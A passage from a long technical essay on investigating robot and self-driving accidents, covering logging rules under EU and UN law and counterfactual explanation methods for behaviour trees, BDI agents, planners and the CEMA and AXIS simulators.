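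When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. A footnote recommends considering storage for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. National and regional laws determine who can obtain the data, and access can itself be disputed, as it was after a robotaxi crash in San Francisco in 2023.

Regulation 157 is designed for cars with a driver who can take over, so it doesn't fit robotaxis. The UN forum responsible for it scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. IEEE Spectrum reports that IEEE, which introduced a recorder standard for ordinary cars in 2004, has added one for self-driving cars.

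### The EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and checking how it operates in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and these include the input data that led to a match. A provider of any other high-risk system might satisfy the article with a complete decision record or with a much less detailed one.

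Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths and serious injuries. The provider normally has 15 days to report one, or 10 if someone has died. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who wants to replay the accident with a different setting should therefore work on a copy.

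None of these three articles applies directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law. For other machines, a regulation of July 2026 delayed the logging duty. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan (Mahale, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, 2026). For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both new dates. Article 19 is in the same part of the Act as Article 12, and its dates changed too.

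It is less clear whether Article 73 applies yet. The delay doesn't cover its chapter, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those are delayed. A provider could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report an accident that happens before the new dates. Mahale treats Article 86, the right to an explanation in the same chapter, as having applied since 2 August 2026. On that reading, Article 73 applies already, and people can demand explanations 16 months before providers have to keep the logs that would support them.

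Mahale mainly examines what those logs would need to contain for someone to work out which part of a system caused an outcome. The systems are AI agents that reach a decision in several steps, such as looking up a document and then calling another program. Some steps involve random choices, and Mahale uses an invented four-step chain to show why the log should include the random numbers behind those choices.

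In the chain, step 2 picks 0 or 1 at random. Step 4 copies that value nine times out of ten and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of the two values, and steps 1 and 3 have no effect. Suppose steps 2 and 4 both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. To measure how much a step mattered, an investigator can redo its choice at random many times, rerun the later steps each time, and see how the average outcome changes.

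If the later steps get fresh random numbers, redoing either the useless step 1 or step 2 lowers the average outcome to 0.5, because step 2 makes a new random choice in both cases. If the later steps reuse their original random numbers, redoing step 1 changes nothing, while redoing step 2 still lowers the average to 0.5, so the investigator can tell the two steps apart.

Reusing the random numbers can still mislead. In the one run in ten where step 4 reverses the value, the outcome is 0.5 whatever step 2 picks, so step 2 appears to have no effect. If the log includes the random numbers, a reader can at least recognise those runs. Mahale has not tried the method on a system in use, but the point also applies to a robot whose planner generates candidate movements at random. Unless the log includes the candidates or the random numbers, replaying the same inputs may produce different alternatives.

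Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. They are late, and according to Mahale, the July regulation gives this as one of the reasons for the delay. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, while a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still at an earlier stage of consultation. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard.

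*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that log formats under such standards could include inputs, outputs, confidence, the model's version, its data sources and any external actions. A log like that would often be enough to replay a decision, but the list doesn't include options the system rejected.

### When there is no log

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, affects who loses a court case when a record is missing, though it doesn't specify what manufacturers must record. It covers software as well as physical goods and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

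A person injured by a robot normally has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Under Article 9 of the directive, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes under Article 10 that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, if she shows that it is likely and the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

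The cyclist in the kerb accident could use these rules to demand the robot's decision record. The court will presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds a list of rejected alternatives. But the manufacturer can't withhold a list the robot never made, so a company worried about lawsuits might prefer to record as little as possible.

The directive partly counters that incentive. A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the preamble's example is a product that lacks a legally required logging function. This covers alternatives only if some law requires the machine to log them, but a manufacturer that has recorded little will also struggle to rebut the presumption for complex cases. Under the preamble, disclosure can also include new documents compiled from evidence the company already has.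 A court might therefore obtain a list of the manoeuvres the planner could propose, which would show whether the kerb robot was able to reverse at all.

### The case for recording only events

Event logs take up much less space. Even at 100 bytes each, the 2,500 entries suggested for cars would total a quarter of a megabyte. A robot writing 5-kilobyte TRACE records ten times a second would produce that much in five seconds. The usual solution is tiered storage, which works better for collisions than for unnoticed mistakes like those of the taxis in Austin.

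Another objection is privacy. The recorder that Winkle and colleagues planned for the assisted-living flat would probably have stored video, voice recordings and the user's position in her own home. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from logs even after an organisation has replaced names with pseudonyms or aggregated the data.

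The privacy objection applies mainly to the inputs, such as video. An entry like "reverse: rejected, rear camera blocked" identifies nobody. If privacy law requires a company to delete its video after a few days, a list of alternatives is one of the more useful records it can keep, although an investigator will no longer be able to check the list against the video.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern for detailed lists. Someone with hundreds of scored movements from every decision could learn a lot about how a planner balances speed against safety, and perhaps copy it. This justifies restricting who reads the log, but the log should still be kept. The Product Liability Directive, for example, requires courts to take account of trade secrets when they order disclosure and allows them to keep the evidence confidential. I suspect some manufacturers are more worried about what the log would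 show, since a record that a robot evaluated a safer action but didn't take it would be hard to explain in court.

The table below compares the rules. "Optional" means that a manufacturer can leave the item out and still comply.

| Rule | Inputs | Choice | Reason | Alternatives | How long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box, 2022 draft | Optional | Optional | Optional | No field | Until overwritten | Not specified |
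| IEEE 7001, level 4 for investigators (draft) | Yes | High-level decisions | Yes | Not required | Not specified in the levels | Accident investigators |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | Only listed events, such as emergency manoeuvres | From a fixed list | No | Until overwritten | Depends on national and regional law |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Only specified for remote biometric identification | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | At least six months | The provider, and authorities on request |
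| Product Liability Directive | No recording duty | No recording duty | No recording duty | No recording duty | Not specified | An injured claimant, by court order |

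## A social robot that works out the alternatives when asked

An investigator who has a robot's inputs and software can sometimes work out alternatives that the robot never logged. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a way to automate this. Unlike TRACE, which logs alternatives with every decision, the system stores a short history of what the robot sensed and did, and computes alternatives only when someone asks a question such as "Why did you end the task and not repeat it?" It works for robots that run on *behaviour trees*, a common way of organising decisions in robotics and computer games.

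### How a behaviour tree chooses

The end points of a behaviour tree, its leaves, either check a condition or carry out an action. The nodes above them determine which leaves run and in what order. Suppose the kerb robot ran on this small tree:

- Fallback
  - Sequence
    - Condition: is the gap at least five seconds?
    - Action: cross
  - Action: wait
  - Action: reverse onto the pavement

The program sends a signal, called a *tick*, at regular intervals to the top node, which passes it down. Each node that receives the tick runs and returns Success, Failure or Running, which means it hasn't finished. A node that the tick never reaches has the status Invalid.

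A *sequence* node runs its children in order, stops at the first one that doesn't succeed, and returns Success only if they all succeed. A *fallback* node also runs its children in order, but it stops at the first one that doesn't fail and returns Failure only if they all fail. Designers use sequences for steps that must all work, and fallbacks for options in order of preference.

With the van four seconds away, the condition returns Failure, so the sequence stops before "cross" and also returns Failure. The fallback then tries "wait", which returns Running, and the tick ends. The robot doesn't try reversing because that comes after waiting, and waiting hasn't failed.

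### From a stored history to an answer

The system records an entry in memory each time a node runs. The entry holds what the node returned, the action it chose (if any), and any changes to the *state variables*, the values that the tree reads and writes, such as the gap to the van. The system can rebuild the whole state as it was at any moment from the starting values and the recorded changes.

It then builds a causal model, partly from the tree. Each node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned, and each action node gets a third for the action it chose. The tree's rules determine how these variables are linked. In a sequence, for example, a node runs only if the one before it succeeded.

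Someone who knows the robot has to supply the rest. For each leaf, they list the state variables it reads, the ones it can change and the actions it can choose. They also provide a *state model* of how the variables affect one another. The causal model keeps separate copies of a variable for different points in the tick, because otherwise a node that reads a value and then changes it would appear to be its own cause.

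The system runs each leaf's own code on the altered inputs, so nobody has to describe how the leaf makes its choice. This amounts to replaying one node at a time, and it is the main reason to expect the method's explanations to be faithful.

A question takes the form why(fact, foil), where the fact and the foil are values of the same variable that can't both be true. To answer it, the system:

1. rebuilds the state at the moment in question
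2. discards every variable that could not have influenced the one in the question
3. changes each remaining variable in turn to every other value it could have had, and recomputes everything that depends on it
4. keeps each change that produces the foil
5. tries pairs of changes if no single change works, then larger groups up to a set limit

Continuous quantities such as time have too many values to try each one, so the search moves through them in steps. The search returns every answer it finds at the smallest size that works.

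Someone might ask why the kerb robot's crossing action didn't run. Five variables could have influenced that: whether the fallback, the sequence and the condition each ran, what the condition returned, and the gap. Stopping any of the three nodes from running wouldn't have made the robot cross, but changing the condition's result to Success would have, and so would a gap of five seconds or more. The search therefore gives two reasons, that the check failed and that the gap was four seconds. The questioner probably wanted the second.

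No change to the van would have led to reversing. The search finds only that reversing would have run if waiting had failed, so an investigator learns that the designers put reversing last, after an action that hardly ever fails. But if the tree had no reversing node, the model would have no variable for it and nobody could ask about it.

### The exercise that ended early

Love and colleagues' own example is a robot that leads a memory exercise. It shows the user a sequence of symbols, and the user repeats them from memory. After a wrong answer, the robot ends the task, and a caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence instead. With *d* for the robot's decision, the question is

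why(*d* = EndTask, *d* = RepeatSequence)

and the answer pairs a reason with a counterfactual:

⟨UserFrustration = 0.8, (UserFrustration ≤ 0.7, *d* = RepeatSequence)⟩

The robot ended the task because the user's frustration was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.7 or lower, it would have repeated the sequence. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a logged run. If the search moved in steps of 0.1, the tree's real cut-off could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8.

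The caregiver can ask a follow-up question by using the reason as the new fact and the counterfactual value as the new foil. Here that would be "Why was the frustration 0.8 and not 0.7?" In Love and colleagues' simulation of this exercise, none of the tree's nodes changes the user's frustration, so the question would probably lead only to the user's initial frustration value.

Tracing the user's errors would be more useful. The node that chooses between repeating and ending also reads how many errors the user made, which depends partly on the sequence length another node chose earlier. A caregiver could therefore trace the decision back to the errors, then to an eight-symbol sequence, and then to whatever made the robot choose eight symbols.

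The node that set the length may have run in an earlier tick. A variable starts each tick with the value it had at the end of the previous one, so the system can run the same query on the earlier tick. An investigator can therefore trace a bad decision back to one the robot made minutes before.

### Correct answers, and many of them

To test the search, Love and colleagues ran a tree once with default settings and again with one state variable changed. They found the first point where the two runs differed, asked the system why, and checked whether its answers included the variable they had changed.

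They did this 1,800 times with randomly generated trees of two, four or eight leaves and between four and 12 state variables. In 1,113 cases the change made no difference to the robot's behaviour. In the other 687, the system always identified the right variable, in at most 0.37 seconds. They then simulated the memory exercise with a tree of 33 nodes and 26 state variables. The behaviour differed in 196 of 200 runs, and the system identified the right variable in all 196, taking 0.52 seconds on average and 1.30 at most.

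A perfect score was to be expected, because setting the changed variable back to its default should restore the default behaviour, and the search tries every variable that could matter. A miss would have suggested a bug or steps that were too coarse. The state model also matched the rules of the simulation, whereas for a real robot someone would have to write that model from imperfect knowledge of people and places.

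The test doesn't penalise long answers either. For the memory exercise, the system returned almost ten explanations per question on average, and 37 in the worst case.

A more specific foil can shorten the list of reasons. *Towards Explainable Proactive Robot Interactions for Groups of People in Unstructured Environments* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2024) describes an earlier system by the same researchers, in which a camera in an office hallway stood in for a robot that chooses whom to greet. When asked simply why it had chosen person C, the system gave 11 reasons, including that it hadn't been busy with something else. When asked why it hadn't chosen person A, it gave two. But when asked why it hadn't given A the same kind of greeting, it found no single change that would have been enough, but many pairs of changes that would have been.

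### A language model with the same information

Language models can also answer questions about a robot's log without a formal query. Love and colleagues gave two models, phi4 and deepseek-r1:32b, a description of the exercise, the tree, the state model, the recorded history and some examples of correct explanations. They then asked the models for either one reason or a full set of reasons with counterfactuals. Both models are small enough to run on a single desktop computer.

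| Method | Found the changed variable | Answers citing a variable that doesn't exist | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the tree | 100% | None | 0.5 s |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, full set | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b, full set | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

The one-reason figures slightly understate how often the models were correct, since a model could name a correct reason other than the changed variable. When deepseek-r1:32b gave one reason, 59% of its answers named a variable that the search also found. Some of the invented variables were misspellings of real ones, while others, such as "CompletionStatus", matched nothing in the tree.

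Much larger models would probably do better, and Love and colleagues concede that splitting the work into several prompts might also help. They tested neither approach, but they expect invented reasons to persist. An investigator who prefers a language model could at least check its answer by making the change it names and running the tree again.

The two approaches also work well together. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) gave a physical home-assistance robot a separate explainer for each of its modules. The explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model, and a language model turns its output into ordinary sentences. For other modules, a language model produces the whole explanation. Across 180 combinations of scenario and question, this arrangement identified root causes more often and made fewer false statements than a single language model explaining the whole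 robot.

### Reading a log backwards

An older approach explains a decision from the log alone, without rerunning anything. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues built it for agents programmed with beliefs, goals and plans. A plan lists the steps to take when a certain event occurs and a certain condition holds. The agent logs each belief it gains, each plan it selects and each action it performs.

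The system answers a why-question by following this log backwards. In one example, a robot lifts some rubble because it selected a plan that included lifting. It selected that plan partly because it believed it was at position (5, 5). The user can click on that belief to ask where it came from, and continue until the chain reaches something the robot perceived or something the programmer put there at the start.

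This approach needs no state model, so a badly written model can't cause errors. But it explains only what happened. From the log of the memory exercise, it could report that frustration was 0.8 when the robot ended the task, but not that 0.7 would have changed the decision.

The log includes alternatives, because the agent records every plan that applied as well as the one it selected, but Koeman and colleagues left "Why didn't you...?" questions to later work. By default, their agent selects the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them, so the true answer to such a question may be that the other plan came later in the file, much as reversing came last in the kerb robot's tree.

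*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) has since added contrastive questions for agents of this general type, known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. In its example, an agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague, Ann, was not in her office. Adding "instead of a colleague's card" to the question reduces the answer to two parts: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using it.

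### Whether the answers help people

Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested the explanations in *What Would I Do If...?* on members of the public. A robot stood in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days and tried to start conversations. It scored each person it saw by how engaged they seemed and how confident it was that it had detected them correctly. The robot waved at the person with the highest score if that score was high enough, and otherwise it greeted nobody in particular.

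People who came up to the robot saw a photograph of its latest decision on its tablet, with one of three randomly chosen texts. Of the 92 participants, 30 read only what the robot had done. Another 31 also read a reason, for example that it had addressed Person A because A was looking at it. The remaining 31 read the reason and a counterfactual, such as that it would have addressed Person B if A had been looking away. Everyone then answered one multiple-choice question about what the robot would do if a man called Bob were also there. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

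Love and colleagues report that people who read a reason predicted the robot better than those who read only the description (β = 0.43, *p* < 0.05). Those who also read a counterfactual did no better than the description group (β = −0.14, *p* = 0.43) and worse than the reason group (β = −0.57, *p* < 0.05). The coefficients are consistent with differences in average score, since 0.43 and 0.14 add up to 0.57.

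These numbers don't fit the average scores printed beside them, which are 0.06 for the description, 0.23 for the reason and 0.03 for the reason with a counterfactual. The largest gap between those averages is 0.20, which could easily be chance with about 30 people in a group and scores this spread out. The reason group scores highest in both sets of numbers, so the direction may be right, but I wouldn't rely on the size of the effect.

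The researchers suggest that the extra sentence gave people too much to take in. It might also have made some people think the robot would rather have talked to someone else. The researchers measured neither confusion nor mental effort, so both explanations are guesses.

Other studies give some support to the result. *ACTER (2024)* found that counterfactual explanations of simulated motorway crashes didn't help non-experts diagnose and correct the failure. In Winikoff's own study, people somewhat preferred contrastive answers, and there was some evidence that such answers increased their trust and their confidence that the system was correct, which isn't necessarily good after an accident. But explaining had no clear benefit over not explaining, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

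A report that the injured cyclist will read should therefore give the reason in plain words and add a counterfactual only if it answers something she asked. The full list can go in an appendix for engineers, who have more time than a student passing through a hall. The word "counterfactual" can also be kept for the appendix. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) dropped the word from its study because it had confused people in preliminary trials.

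### What the search takes for granted

The method needs a controller with readable parts. It can treat a single leaf of the tree as a black box, even one that contains a neural network, but it doesn't work on a robot that runs on one large network, because there is no tree to search. As with any replay, the operator also has to keep the exact software version the robot was running.

Love and colleagues say their biggest limitation is the assumption that nothing happens at random. Each leaf must return the same result whenever it gets the same inputs. They ensured this in the simulated exercise by fixing the random numbers, but real robots drop things and lose connections.

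Simulation also lets the search recompute the user's response when it tries a shorter sequence of symbols. A real user can't take the test afresh, so the system would need a model of how she would have done. Part of the answer would then be an outcome counterfactual, with the uncertainty that brings.

Mistakes in the domain knowledge are hard to notice. If the programmer forgets to list the number of errors among the things a leaf can change, the search won't trace the errors back to that leaf, but the answers it does return will look complete.

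The search also assumes the recorded state is correct. If the robot misread a squint as frustration, the answer would not reveal the mistake. The greeting robot did a little better because its model included its confidence in each detection, so it could give low confidence as a reason. A confident mistake would still look like a correct reading, and an investigator would need the camera images to find it. The system's memory holds only the values that the robot derived from those images.

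## Planners and self-driving cars: forcing the other option and simulating the result

A behaviour tree checks its conditions in a fixed order, so a search can find the condition that settled the choice. Many robots and self-driving cars instead predict where several courses of action would lead, score each one, and take the one with the best score. To find out why such a machine chose one option over another, an investigator can force it to take the other option and see what gets worse. She can also simulate the scene many times and look for what was different in the runs where the machine acted differently.

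### Putting the foil into the plan

An automated planner takes a list of possible actions, a description of the current situation, a goal and a way of scoring plans, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with a good score. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) answer questions about why a plan does one thing rather than another by turning the alternative, called the foil, into a constraint. The same planner solves the constrained problem, and the user compares the new plan with the original.

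In the main example, two robots called Tom and Jerry have to move two pallets around a warehouse. In the original plan, Jerry carries both pallets while Tom prepares the shelves, and the job takes 20 minutes. A user might ask why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since Tom stops beside it early on. To find out, the software creates a new fact, "Tom has loaded pallet 2", which only that action can make true, and adds it to the goal. The new plan takes 23.5 minutes, so the answer is that having Tom load the pallet would add three and a half minutes.

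Forbidding an action works in much the same way. The software creates a fact that is true at the start, has the action make it false, and requires it to be true at the end. The planner needs no changes, because it still receives an ordinary planning problem.

To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. All but 11 were why-questions, and 151 fell into seven types that the method can handle:

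| Question | Times asked | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan? | 75 | Forbids A |
| Why A at this point and not B? | 35 | Keeps the plan up to that point and puts B next |
| Why isn't A in the plan? | 17 | Requires A |
| Why isn't A before (or after) B? | 10 | Requires the other order |
| Why does A happen outside this period? | 6 | Allows A only within the period |
| Why does A happen at this time and not earlier (or later)? | 6 | Requires A earlier or later |
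| Why doesn't A happen in this period? | 2 | Requires A within the period |

The question "Why did the robot wait in the cycle lane and not reverse?" belongs in the second row. If the kerb robot used a planner of this kind, an investigator could keep everything up to the moment it stopped and make "reverse" the next action. As with the behaviour tree, this works only if reversing is one of the planner's actions.

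The planner may also satisfy the wording of a foil without doing what the questioner meant. Asked why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, it produces a 23-minute plan in which Tom prepares the shelf but neither robot uses it. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter constraint that required the action to contribute to a goal. The planner then had Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately pick it up again, and the plan grew to 29 minutes.

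A kerb robot forced to "reverse" could back up ten centimetres and stop in the lane again. The investigator would get a more useful answer by specifying the result she wants, such as the robot reaching the pavement within three seconds.

### Slow answers and better plans

Adding constraints can make a planning problem much harder, so Krarup and colleagues tested how long the planner takes to answer. They generated 840 constrained problems from 12 problems in standard planning exercises about astronauts' schedules, stacks of crates and lifts. The median delay was under four seconds for each of the 12. Users can also add constraints one after another, and in a separate test the planner handled 12 successive constraints on 20 of 30 problems.

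The planner failed to solve 86 of the 840 problems within the time limit, which was usually three minutes. None of these was provably impossible. So if a planner finds no plan in which the robot reverses, the accident report shouldn't say that the robot could not have reversed.

Some of the forced plans were better than the originals. In one crate-stacking problem, swapping a single action shortened the plan from 256 time units to 171. The original search had missed the better plan, and the constraint led the planner to it. In an accident investigation, another possible answer to "Why A and not B?" is therefore that the planner would have chosen B but never found it. In that case, the fault lies in the search or its time limit, and the costs may be fine.

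In a user study, 20 volunteers questioned the Tom and Jerry plan. Half saw the original and forced plans with their costs and the differences highlighted, while the other half saw only the plans. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Krarup and colleagues report a *p*-value of about 0.0000001, which is too small for their test statistic if each of the 20 people counts once. They probably treated each person's several ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

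Everyone in the study received a forced plan, so the results can't show whether forced plans are better than no explanation. The study also measured satisfaction, not whether people understood the planner correctly. One participant wanted an explanation "showing the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". Two plans and their costs don't explain that logic, because they show that one option costs more but not why the planner calculates costs the way it does.

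### Two aisles and the price of a collision

The Tom and Jerry plans are scored only on time. A robot that works near people should also consider risk, so its designer must decide how much extra time a given reduction in risk is worth.

Suppose a robot can reach a shelf through either of two aisles. Aisle 1 takes 40 seconds, and the planner estimates a 0.02 probability of a collision. Aisle 2 takes 55 seconds, with a probability of 0.005. The planner calculates

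cost = time + *w* × risk

where *w* is the number of seconds of delay that the designer treats as equivalent to one collision. The two costs are equal when 40 + 0.02*w* = 55 + 0.005*w*, which gives *w* = 1,000 seconds.

| *w*, in seconds | Cost of aisle 1 | Cost of aisle 2 | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 57.5 | Aisle 1 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 60 | Either |
| 2,000 | 80 | 65 | Aisle 2 |

Now suppose that *w* is 500 and the robot takes aisle 1 and hits a worker. An investigator who forces it into aisle 2 sees the cost rise from 50 to 57.5, and might report that the robot avoided aisle 2 because it was worse. But it was worse only because the designer had counted a collision as 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. With any penalty above 1,000 seconds, the robot would have taken the safer aisle. The designer's weighting of time against safety therefore explains the robot's choice.

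A bad risk estimate could have led to the same choice. With *w* still at 500, the robot would have taken aisle 2 if it had estimated the risk in aisle 1 at more than 0.035. If aisle 1 was crowded that day and the true risk was 0.05, the weight may have been reasonable and the robot may have failed to detect some of the people. The investigator can't tell from the totals of 50 and 57.5 whether the choice came from a low weight on collisions or a low estimate of their probability, and so needs the time, the risk and the weight separately.

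She also needs to know whether the planning model was right about the alternative. If a fallen pallet was blocking aisle 2 and the robot's map didn't show it, the forced plan would still send the robot through in 55 seconds. Krarup and colleagues' software checks each forced plan with a separate validation program, but that program uses the original planning model, so this plan would count as valid.

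It therefore makes sense to force the foil twice, once with the map the robot had and once with the map corrected. The first run helps explain the decision, and the second shows whether the other route was really open, which is the start of an outcome counterfactual.

### CEMA: simulating the scene a hundred times

A self-driving car's plan also depends on what other drivers will do, which is harder to list than pallets and shelves. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method for explaining decisions of this kind. CEMA needs only a simulator that can produce different ways the scene might have unfolded, not a hand-written causal model.

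They tested it with IGP2, a planner that predicts where each nearby vehicle is heading and simulates its own options against those predictions. In one scenario, another vehicle moves in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes to the left lane. To explain the lane change, CEMA goes through these steps:

1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change. To look for causes in other drivers' behaviour, it goes back further, to the start of the car's previous action.
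2. It runs the scene forward 100 times. In each run it picks a destination and a path for every other vehicle at random, according to the probabilities that IGP2 predicted, while the car plans its own route.
3. It marks each run 1 if the car still changes lanes and 0 if it doesn't.
4. It describes each run with yes-or-no features, such as whether the other vehicle braked, stopped, turned right or was slower than the car. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts the 1s and 0s from the features, and ranks the features by their weights.
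5. It turns the highest-ranked causes into a sentence.

Suppose that the other vehicle brakes in 60 of the 100 runs, and that the car changes lanes in 54 of those 60 but in only four of the other 40. Braking then ranks high because it separates the runs where the car changes lanes well from those where it doesn't. A vehicle that behaves the same way whether or not the car changes lanes ranks low.

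CEMA also reports what the car gained. It compares the average travel time, acceleration and number of collisions in the runs with the lane change to those in the runs without it. In the example, the largest difference is in travel time. CEMA tells the passenger that the lane change will shorten the trip because the other vehicle will be slower. If the passenger asks why, it adds that the other vehicle will slow down and turn right. For a contrastive question such as "Why aren't you going straight?", it compares the runs containing the foil with the runs containing the fact.

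The ranking shows which features accompany the decision, but not whether changing one of them alone would reverse it. Drivers usually brake before turning right, so the two features tend to occur in the same runs, and the regression attributes part of the effect to each. To find out which one mattered, an investigator needs to also simulate the vehicle braking and then going straight.

The ranking can also omit causes. The features describe how vehicles move, so rain or a dirty camera can't appear as a cause. Events more than five seconds before the moment of the question can't appear either, because the researchers' version discards older data.

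### How well CEMA's explanations hold up

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenarios: the lane change, a right turn at a junction, a roundabout, and a merge into a queue of cars. They judged that the causes CEMA identified agreed with expert explanations in the earlier paper that introduced IGP2. This was not an independent check, because Stefano Albrecht co-wrote both papers. Four scenarios are also too few to give an error rate.

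CEMA still put the same important causes at the top when the number of vehicles in the lane-change scenario was raised to 20, which gave it 180 features to rank. In tests with between five and 100 simulated runs, it identified the right causes even from small samples, although the ranking became clearer with more runs.

The last test concerned errors in the car's predictions. The researchers made the predictions vaguer by adding a number α to the probability of every path and rescaling. If *d* is the number of possible paths and θ the original probability of one of them, its new probability is

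(θ + α) ÷ (1 + *d*α)

If the car gives three paths probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, an α of 0.1, the setting for the main experiments, changes them to 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. With α at 31.62, the highest value tested, all three are close to one third. The importance of each cause changed little over this range.

That is reassuring if the predicted probabilities are slightly wrong. But the test only changes how often each predicted path occurs, and IGP2 predicts at most three paths for each vehicle. If a real driver did something that wasn't among them, smoothing would not add it. The stability could also hide overconfidence. If the car pulled out because it was far too confident that another driver would stop, the ranking might look much the same as it would with a sensible prediction.

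To compare CEMA's explanations with human ones, the researchers had 54 people watch animations of the scenarios and explain the car's behaviour in their own words. They selected 25 good explanations for each scenario and mixed them with five from CEMA. Another 200 people rated samples of these from 1 to 5.

CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3 when the survey marked them in bold, and the human explanations scored 0.16 lower. The gap was wider when CEMA's explanations were unmarked. Some of the reported *p*-values don't match the standard errors beside them, so the safest conclusion is that CEMA did about as well as careful amateurs.

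The raters had seen only an animation, so they couldn't know what had determined the car's decision. Their scores therefore measure how convincing an explanation sounded, and a false one might have scored just as well. CEMA's explanations are more likely to be faithful because the method runs the car's planner, but the survey didn't test whether they were.

Participants who had already read the explanations also rated their trust in self-driving cars 0.11 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't. The explanations included human ones as well as CEMA's, so the difference can't be credited to CEMA alone.

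### Letting a language model ask the questions

CEMA samples whatever the predictions make likely, but an investigator often has a more specific question. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnar, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called AXIS, in which a language model chooses the simulations. It can add or remove a vehicle, change a vehicle's behaviour from a given moment onward, or query what a vehicle was doing. It revises its explanation after each simulation, for up to ten rounds.

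In the lane-change scenario, one language model specified two runs, one without the vehicle in front and one in which that vehicle didn't merge. The car stayed in its lane both times. These runs apply the but-for test to the decision and separate causes that CEMA's ranking might group together. An investigator can also check the runs without relying on the language model's account of them.

The researchers tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. Its explanations were rated 0.23 to 0.64 points higher for correctness, on a five-point scale, than those the same models gave without a simulator. With four of the five models, the explanations also made it easier to predict where the car was going. Results for predicting the car's next action were mixed, and were worse than without the simulator for three models.

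Another language model gave all of these ratings, and no people took part. The comparison also favours AXIS because Gyevnar and colleagues counted its highest-scoring explanation from any round for each question, while the models without a simulator had only one attempt. The judge scored correctness against an expert's answer, which an investigator wouldn't have, so she would have to use the final explanation. The researchers found that later explanations were sometimes worse because the model relied too much on the latest simulation.

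### When simulated people behave differently from real ones

In the junction scenario, a passenger asks CEMA whether entering without stopping could have caused a collision. It answers that "A collision would not have occurred", because the other vehicle was turning left and had stopped. CEMA states this outcome counterfactual without a hedge, but the other drivers in its simulations follow the car's own predictions. If the car misjudged a driver, the simulations repeat the error and the answer is still unhedged.

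Those predictions belong in a decision counterfactual even if they were wrong, because they helped determine what the car did. In an outcome counterfactual, an investigator should replace them with the best available account of how the people involved would have reacted.

In the kerb accident, the result depends heavily on that account. Reversing prevents the collision only if the cyclist rides no faster than 7.2 metres per second. Suppose nobody measured her speed, and the simulator draws it evenly from a range and assumes that she won't brake. If the range is 5 to 7 metres per second, reversing works in every run. If the range is 5 to 9, reversing fails in 45% of runs, or in about 22% if half of the simulated cyclists brake in time. All three versions of the simulator could replay the robot's original decision perfectly.

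More simulated runs don't help with this, because they only make the estimate for the simulated cyclists more precise. It would be better to compare those cyclists with real ones, for example in recordings of other times a robot reversed out of a cycle lane. Where there are no such recordings, an investigator can report the results for several plausible kinds of cyclist. If reversing avoids the collision for nearly all of them, "would probably have avoided the collision" is a fair summary. The same difficulty arises when a company compares its robotaxi with a simulated human driver, as one did after the 2026 crash in Santa Monica.

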